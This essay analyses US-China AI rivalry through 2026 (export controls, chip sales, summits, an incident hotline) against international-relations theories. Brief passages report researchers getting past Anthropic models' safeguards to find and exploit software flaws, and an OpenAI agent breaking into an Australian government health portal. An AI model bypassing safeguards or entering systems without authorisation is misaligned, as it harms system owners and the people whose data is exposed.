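| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
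| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Hardly at all | To a limited extent |

A limit on the number of very large data centres could start sooner than rules on what they compute, because satellites can already find most of them. The limit would have to leave out smaller sites, and governments would have to decide, partly on political grounds, how much cheating they could tolerate there. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, the American and Soviet governments faced a similar choice in their test-ban talks. Each chose the number of inspections it wanted based on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on technical advice. They couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

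Realists can argue that the technology is missing because governments have little reason to make inspection easier, since the secrets inspectors would have to see are a source of power. Chatham House says the United States has no incentive to bind its own AI industry through an international agreement. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead.

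Institutionalists can reply that better ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons possible. A neutral data centre would be the kind of institution they have in mind, since it would give each government information about the other without requiring trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is a joint study by American, Chinese and European scholars of how the two countries could cooperate on such checks.

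Coe and Vaynman's theory supports part of each view. It holds that two governments may both want a deal and be able to check it, yet fail to reach one because neither can credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn. Technology that showed inspectors only the result of a test would make that promise less important. The two views differ on whether Washington and Beijing would pay to build this technology before they had a treaty that needed it.

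## Are states sharing, restricting or racing?

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted an international cap on its AI. Much of their behavior fits every theory, since they all predict that two rivals with no agreement will compete. To tell the theories apart, we need cases in which a state did something that at least one theory had ruled out.

### What each theory predicts

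Offensive realists expect a state's decisions about AI to protect a lead or help it catch up, while defensive realists expect some restraint once a state has a comfortable lead. Institutionalists expect more sharing and less racing where a shared body lets governments monitor one another and penalizes cheating. Without such a body, they expect roughly the same behavior as realists do.

| Conduct | Offensive realists expect | Defensive realists expect | Institutionalists expect |
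|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Only with allies who help against the rival | Also with the rival, if it makes the rival safer but no stronger | Most sharing among states with common rules for recipients |
| Restricting rivals | As much denial as possible, however large the lead | Denial up to the point where it provokes more than it weakens | Allies coordinating through a body that reviews members' sales |
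| Accepting limits | Only limits that preserve or widen a lead | Limits a state can check, if it could survive being cheated | Lasting limits, where both sides want restraint and can detect cheating |
| Racing | Racing for as long as the rival could catch up | Racing mainly when attack looks easy or the rival looks hostile | Racing that slows once a rule reassures both sides |

Each of these expectations could turn out wrong, and the observations below would count against them.

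| Conduct | Against offensive realists | Against defensive realists | Against institutionalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | The leader gives its rival something that adds to the rival's power | The leader withholds safety knowledge that the rival could not turn into power | States share as widely without rules as with them |
| Restricting rivals | The leader loosens its controls while the rival is close behind | The leader keeps tightening although its lead is secure and the rival retaliates | Allies who all want denial build no common body, or build one that changes nothing |
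| Accepting limits | The leader accepts a cap that lets its rival catch up | A secure leader refuses a balanced cap that it could check | Both sides want a limit and could check it, but still refuse |
| Racing | The leader slows down while the rival is close | The leader speeds up although its lead is secure and the rival holds back | A working agreement leaves the pace unchanged |

Relations between the United States and China are a poor test of institutionalism because they lack several conditions the theory requires, such as quick detection of cheating. Relations between the United States and its allies are a fairer test.

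### American chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced controls on advanced AI chips, the supercomputers that use them and the equipment for making them. The official reason, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was that China wanted AI to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Realists describe this kind of concern about relative position.

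Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip for China that fell just outside the limits, and DeepSeek trained its models on it. In *DeepSeek*, Heim and Huang judged that the H800 performed much like the H100 for that training, and so dated the first real restrictions to October 2023, when BIS tightened the rule. In December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also widened American control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

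In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and partners, capped exports to many other countries, and made refusal likely for the most sensitive destinations. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported.

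Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will provide companies based in China or other restricted countries with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is low, since DeepSeek used 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the requirement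 also applies to data centre operators that had no part in importing the chips. The law firm doubts that BIS has the legal power to do all this, because BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access.

The United States took about three years to act on a gap that its own rules had created. Offensive realists would have expected it to move faster.

### Selling chips to a rival

Offensive realists have more trouble explaining the US decision to loosen its chip export controls. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip much more powerful than those BIS had been allowing. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026. These included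 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100, so the approved chips equal almost a fifth of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China could use in 2026. The United States had offered a large amount of compute to a rival about half a year behind it in AI.

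The rule did protect the American position in some ways. Exporters had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and could send China at most half as many of each product as they shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. But the rule's stated aim was to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which is a weaker standard than keeping the gap as wide as possible. If the United States added 20 units of compute to its earlier 72 and China added 10 to its earlier 10, the American lead would grow from 62 units to 72, but the ratio would fall from about seven to one to under five to one. The real ratio would be higher because only American buyers can get the newer chips.

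Grieco's formula can justify the sale if China would have gained nearly as much without it. Suppose the sale is worth 1 to the United States and 4 to China. If refusing would leave both with nothing, the United States should refuse when k, its sensitivity to relative gains, is above a third. But if China would respond to a refusal by making its own chips, worth 3 to it, the gap is 3 either way, and the United States should sell however high k is.

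China's chipmakers can't yet fill that gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per unit of memory will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that Nvidia will produce roughly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Chinese memory production could grow faster than forecast, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

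Supporters of the sales also argue that, in the longer term, Chinese developers who keep using American chips will do less to improve Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives this some support. It describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. If so, sales would slow the move to Huawei, but they would also strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime.

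China let in few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the US had approved for export. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The next month China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China without explaining why, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

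Beijing restricted the chips because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors, accepting slower AI progress now to depend less on foreign chips later. A government that wanted the best possible AI models as soon as possible would have taken them. The decision fits the realist view that states rely on themselves. It also fits what Kyle Chan told Congress, that Chinese policymakers care more about wide use of AI than about the most advanced systems. Beijing may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition.

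### Rare earths

China can also withhold goods. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and electronics, and of the magnets themselves. Trump and Xi then negotiated in South Korea, and both governments suspended their measures. The American suspension began on 10 November and was for one year, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

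The exchange resembles tit for tat, since each side held back because the other did, without an international body to enforce the bargain. Institutionalists could say that the lack of enforcement made the truce fragile, because either side could resume restrictions after a year. Realists could say that the truce held because each side could hurt the other. Defensive realism explains this episode better than offensive realism does, because a tighter American rule had provoked a response damaging enough that Washington suspended the rule.

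Trump announced the H200 sales a month after the truce began. China's hold on rare earths may have influenced him, but Nvidia had been lobbying for the sales for months.

### Who may use American models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners in every country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the order. Officials had heard that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both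 models off for everyone.

Washington exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and lifted both restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of imposing the order again.

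Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's order unprecedented. Since 2009, its Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. The department's legal grounds included the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, but the order applied equally to people in Britain and Japan.

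Offensive realists can explain why Washington would keep a dangerous capability from foreigners even at a cost to American companies, but they are less able to explain why it treated allies like rivals. Haste may be part of the reason. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. If other governments act on that argument, the order will have reduced American influence over allies. Institutionalists would point out that no agreement entitled allies to warning or continued access.

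### Copying and publishing models

Chinese developers allegedly obtained some American AI capability without permission. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and others. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts, and outsiders have not seen Moonshot's training data.

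Chinese firms also give away AI capability by publishing their models' weights. This seems hard for realists to explain, because Americans can download the models too. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* offers a practical reason. In July 2025 Moonshot had so few chips to run its new Kimi K2 model that users complained of slow service. Once the weights were public, foreign companies with better chips could run the model for those users. If this explanation is right, American chip restrictions were one reason Chinese firms shared their models.

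Publishing models also suits a country that is behind. The leader learns little from a weaker model, while users elsewhere get a free alternative to American products. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that open models and Chinese chips together could put China at the centre of the world's AI development, though Hugging Face hosts open models and gains from their popularity. Offensive realists would expect Chinese firms to stop publishing their best models once China took the lead, whether by their own choice or Beijing's. If the firms kept publishing, that would count against the theory.

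It is also unclear how far this is a state strategy at all. Companies decide what to release, and Beijing has let them.

### Allies and customers

The United States shares chips through deals with individual countries. In July 2026 it let the United Arab Emirates' government and certain companies there receive AI chips without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) cites the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and their promise to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology. The Emirates also reaffirmed a promise to invest in American data centres. Four months later the remote-access rule required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes to forbidden buyers. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if their suppliers file reports.

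This is close to what offensive realists expect. Washington rewards partners who help it, watches the ones it doubts and can change the terms. A common rule would give partner governments a say. The Diffusion Rule at least set out published tiers, but Washington never enforced it.

Chipmaking equipment is a harder case for institutionalists. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that China needs, and each would lose sales by holding back while the others kept selling. CoCom dealt with this by having members review one another's exports. No comparable body covers AI chips or the machines that make them, and Congress is moving towards coercion instead. The Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The version that negotiators accepted in December 2026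 begins with talks, after which Washington would itself impose controls on foreign companies.

Institutionalists can answer that the allies may want denial less than Washington does. The Dutch firm ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and Keohane never predicted that institutions would form without a shared interest. But the November accord against theft and smuggling suggests some shared interest, and institutions are supposed to help in such cases.

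A likelier reason is that Washington can already reach foreign companies without their governments' help. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million over exports to Huawei that were worth about twice that and shipped from outside the United States. A state with that much power over other countries' firms has less reason to accept a shared rule that would also bind its own. This realist explanation suggests that Washington would need allied rules more if foreign firms came to depend less on American technology.

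### Is either government racing?

Spending on AI is growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year, but most of its customers are companies, which might spend as much if China had no AI industry. Neither the US nor China has offered to slow down. In early June 2026 Trump created a voluntary system in which developers can show powerful models to officials for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

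These steps show that Washington will delay a public release even with China close behind. But they are weak evidence against offensive realism, because they limited who could use the models and didn't stop the companies from developing the next ones. The delays also lasted weeks, compared with an American lead of about half a year.

China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is stronger evidence that a government can put another goal ahead of speed in AI development. The refusal isn't restraint, though, because Beijing is trying to build an industry that can compete without American parts.

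### What the controls have achieved

By December 2026 every route by which Chinese companies get computing power was narrow or under pressure.

| Route | Estimated size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchases | Nearly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 | Nvidia has stopped shipping, and many chips were waiting in Hong Kong |
| Renting abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | Large suppliers need an American licence |
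| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 | Congress is close to requiring trackers on exported chips |
| Chinese-made chips | Huawei's output may be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 | Growing, with memory the main shortage |

The figures are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of an H100. This method leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. No one can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls, and American companies might have been well ahead anyway.

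Chinese companies' efforts to get round the controls are better evidence that the controls matter. The companies would probably not have paid smugglers or rented machines in Malaysia if Chinese chips had worked as well. Data centres in the region have had spare capacity since the remote-access rule, according to a Bloomberg report that Ahmed cites.

The effect on models is less certain. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 as planned. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. The delay was already under way when the November rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of it. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more only if it loses all its overseas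 computing. BIS has given existing suppliers until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences and will judge each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation and limits on rented chips affect different stages of training. The safeguards slow the later training that refines a model, so they affect the next few releases. The chip limits affect pretraining, the long first stage that builds a new model's basic abilities, so they should matter more for the flagship models that follow. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, called 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

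On Artificial Analysis's index of model performance, the best public American model scored 65 points in November and the best Chinese one scored 47. The firm had recently changed its tests, which accounts for some of the difference. Heim and Huang argued in early 2025 that controls work slowly because Chinese companies could keep using the chips they had until those needed replacing. That could explain why the gap stayed small for so long, but it also makes their claim hard to disprove until enough time has passed.

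### Profits, politics and beliefs

Washington tightened its chip export controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, loosened them in 2025 and early 2026, and tightened them again in November 2026. The international system remained anarchic throughout, and the balance of power between the United States and China changed much less than the policy did, so something else must explain the reversals.

Nvidia's access to President Trump helps to explain why it won permission to sell H200 chips to China in 2025. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for the sales. Profit explains why the company wanted them. Customers headquartered in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). But profit alone does not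 explain why Nvidia succeeded, because it had just as much reason to want Chinese customers in 2022 and 2023, when it failed to stop the export controls.

Domestic politics explains the latest change best. In 2025 the Senate passed a bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips, but Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill after the White House objected, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Late in October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denied. Days later Democrats won both houses of Congress. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board. By early December, with no comparable change in Chinese power over those few weeks, negotiators had put three bills on chips and chipmaking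 tools into the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The scandal probably also affected the timing of the remote-access rule, which BIS issued four days after Huang resigned. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale took this as a sign that officials had been divided. Theories that treat the state as a single actor leave out such divisions. China's government looks more like a single actor, at least on chips, since it held back processors that its largest internet companies had arranged to buy.

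The American factions all want the United States to gain relative to China, but their beliefs differ about which policy would achieve this. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks that selling H200s helps China's armed forces. The administration thinks that refusing would give the market to Chinese chipmakers. Realism therefore predicts the terms of the debate much better than its result. It also predicts that no faction would propose selling China the most advanced chips, and none does. Trump himself has repeatedly opposed sales of Blackwell chips.

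The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills, would write that ban into law for at least 18 months. The H200 sales began because one president changed his mind. If the defence bill passes, a president who wanted to allow Blackwell sales too would need Congress to agree.

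## What have international agreements on AI changed so far?

US export controls bind anyone Washington can reach, and a single president can reverse them. Governments have also tried to write AI rules together. Since 2023 they have held four general AI summits, opened one treaty for signature and created a scientific panel at the United Nations. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

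| Agreement | What it requires | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing binding; signatories recognise serious risks and agree to keep meeting | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Governments must protect human rights when they use AI | Signed | Took no part |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Nothing binding; principles for open and inclusive AI | Refused | Signed |
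| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Experts report each year and governments discuss AI | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, 2026 | Nothing binding; principles such as human responsibility for weapons | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | Nothing binding; voluntary cooperation on access to AI | Signed | Signed |
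| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Hold another round of talks and set up the channel | Agreed | Agreed |

Both great powers accepted three of these seven agreements, and the only concrete promise in those three is one they made to each other. What an agreement requires doesn't fully explain who stayed out, since the United States refused the Paris statement, which required nothing.

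### What the summits produced

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it set no limits on anyone. The summit also started a regular scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around the same time, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and government testers have since produced some of the best estimates of how far Chinese models lag. Institutionalists want governments to have such information. But Britain already had a taskforce on advanced AI months before the summit, so it would probably have set up its institute anyway.

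The clearest change in conduct came from companies after the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Three had already published such a policy, one of them only days before the summit. By March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the days around the Paris summit of February 2025, which was the deadline, so the promise probably prompted them to publish.

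The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, changed companies' behavior less than they might have, because each company sets its own risk thresholds and can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Zhipu, the only mainland Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories, was not on METR's list of companies that had published safety policies.

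Meanwhile, more governments signed summit declarations, but the commitments became weaker. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. More than 80 endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, including the United States. At the same summit, US delegate Michael Kratsios said that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration was voluntary. By then the summits had also shifted their focus from catastrophic risk to access and economic growth, which are easier to agree on.

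### The treaty and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it must assess the risks of the AI their public bodies use and give people a way to challenge abuses, but they can choose how to deal with private companies. They do not have to apply the rules to activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. For members of the European Union, the EU's AI law already goes further in most respects. A state could therefore comply fully with the convention without changing anything that matters to the rivalry between the United States and China.

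In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists, which is to summarise the evidence on AI every year without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue, where governments are to discuss AI. The Dialogue's first sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

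The United States was almost alone in voting against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is somewhat hard to explain if it expected the panel to have no effect. It may have feared that the panel's reports would strengthen the case for regulation at home. Or it may simply have disliked the UN and thought a losing vote would have little consequence. The panel could still help narrow the differences between governments' estimates of how dangerous an AI race would be, but the American government would have to trust scientists whose appointment it opposed.

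### Rival hosts

China wants its own international AI organisation. Xi Jinping promoted the World AI Cooperation Organisation in November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that Trump did not attend. Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»* (2025) reported that Xi said it could set governance rules and make AI a public good for the world, and that officials had suggested basing it in Shanghai. The proposal, as Xi presented it, would not obviously limit Chinese developers. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). If the organisation grows out of ties like these, it will look more like one of the two rival orders that Mearsheimer predicted than a body whose rules apply to both powers.

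China also supports rules in principle that it has declined to sign. At the A Coruña meeting on military AI in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. In November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, as El Balad News (2026) reported. The statement also called for continued dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-making machines, so China has an obvious interest in good relations with it, and the statement is therefore weak evidence about China's military plans.

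Britain plans to bring both powers into one agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

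Disclosure and independent checks under the compact would require much more of the United States and China than the Bletchley Declaration did. The G20 cannot enforce its declarations, and in November 2025 its members adopted one in Johannesburg at a meeting the United States boycotted. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The other G20 members could adopt the compact without the United States, or drop the checks to keep it in.

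### The September agreement

The United States and China have gone furthest in bilateral talks. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

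The United States and China had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated that dialogue as specialised work on AI safety, while Beijing saw it more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. Moving AI into the trade talks is closer to the Chinese view. It also fits Keohane's point about linked issues, because a government that broke its word on AI would now put tariff cuts at risk. But a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could also end the AI talks, and the trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

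Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them side by side. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American account and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

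The two governments also use different names for the technology. The American text refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Since they disagree even about the name, the two governments may well struggle to define an incident involving the technology.

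### What an incident channel can do

The obvious model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States launched aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders what the planes were for. Without the message, they could have mistaken the flight for American entry into the war.

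An AI incident makes the problem harder, because an attacker can also phone and call the damage an accident. Suppose an AI agent from China shuts down an American hospital network, and Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that it was deliberate. If Beijing would call whether or not the shutdown was deliberate, Washington learns nothing from the call. But an attacker would seldom report the damage before the victim had noticed it. If China reports half of its accidents before the Americans discover them, and only 5% of its attacks, an early call lowers the chance of an attack from 40% to about 6%.

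With the same numbers, an incident that Washington discovers without a call is 56% likely to be an attack, up from 40% before the channel existed. Reporting only some accidents through the channel therefore makes the unreported ones look more like attacks. The channel's value depends on how quickly each government learns what its own companies' systems have done.

Recent experience isn't encouraging. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably on dedicated technical staff.

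Experts don't yet agree on how serious an AI incident should be before one government calls the other. Triolo would expect a call when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan would expect one for serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Triolo's threshold might lead to frequent calls, since AI agents entered many systems without permission in 2026. With Chan's, years might pass without a call, and neither government would learn much about how the other handles smaller failures. Triolo also said the channel would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information in the alerts.

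Washington and Moscow opened their Cold War hotline in 1963, but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A serious AI incident is much harder to define than a possible nuclear detonation.

### What happened to the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also said there should be no illusions about the two countries' differences. China's published summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human command as topics. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*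 (2026) noted that Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert, or what a government should do after one. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

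On 21 November, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) proposed that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place. It may have been postponed or held quietly.

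On 1 December, China's commerce ministry complained that recent American measures, including the new limits on renting chips abroad, departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險* (2026). Bessent keeps the chip race separate from the talks on AI risk. But if China made progress on AI safety conditional on access to chips, the dialogue would face the relative-gains problem that its narrow agenda was meant to avoid.

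### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi reached what Bessent described as an agreement on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He announced it in a television interview the next day, but no written statement from the talks included it. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in writing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The leaders could agree on a text when they wanted one, although the nuclear sentence was decades old and needed no negotiation.

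Bessent first said that under the agreement between Trump and Xi, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported both statements. If a general approved a campaign and then let software choose 1,000 targets, that would break the first rule but satisfy the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raised the question of whether a commander must approve the whole operation or each strike.

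The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither Xi's quoted words nor the foreign ministry's account included specific limits on military systems. Trump said the two sides had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

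Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this in a statement, as Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* reported. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but the record of it is weaker. It also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which gives little assurance about their successors.

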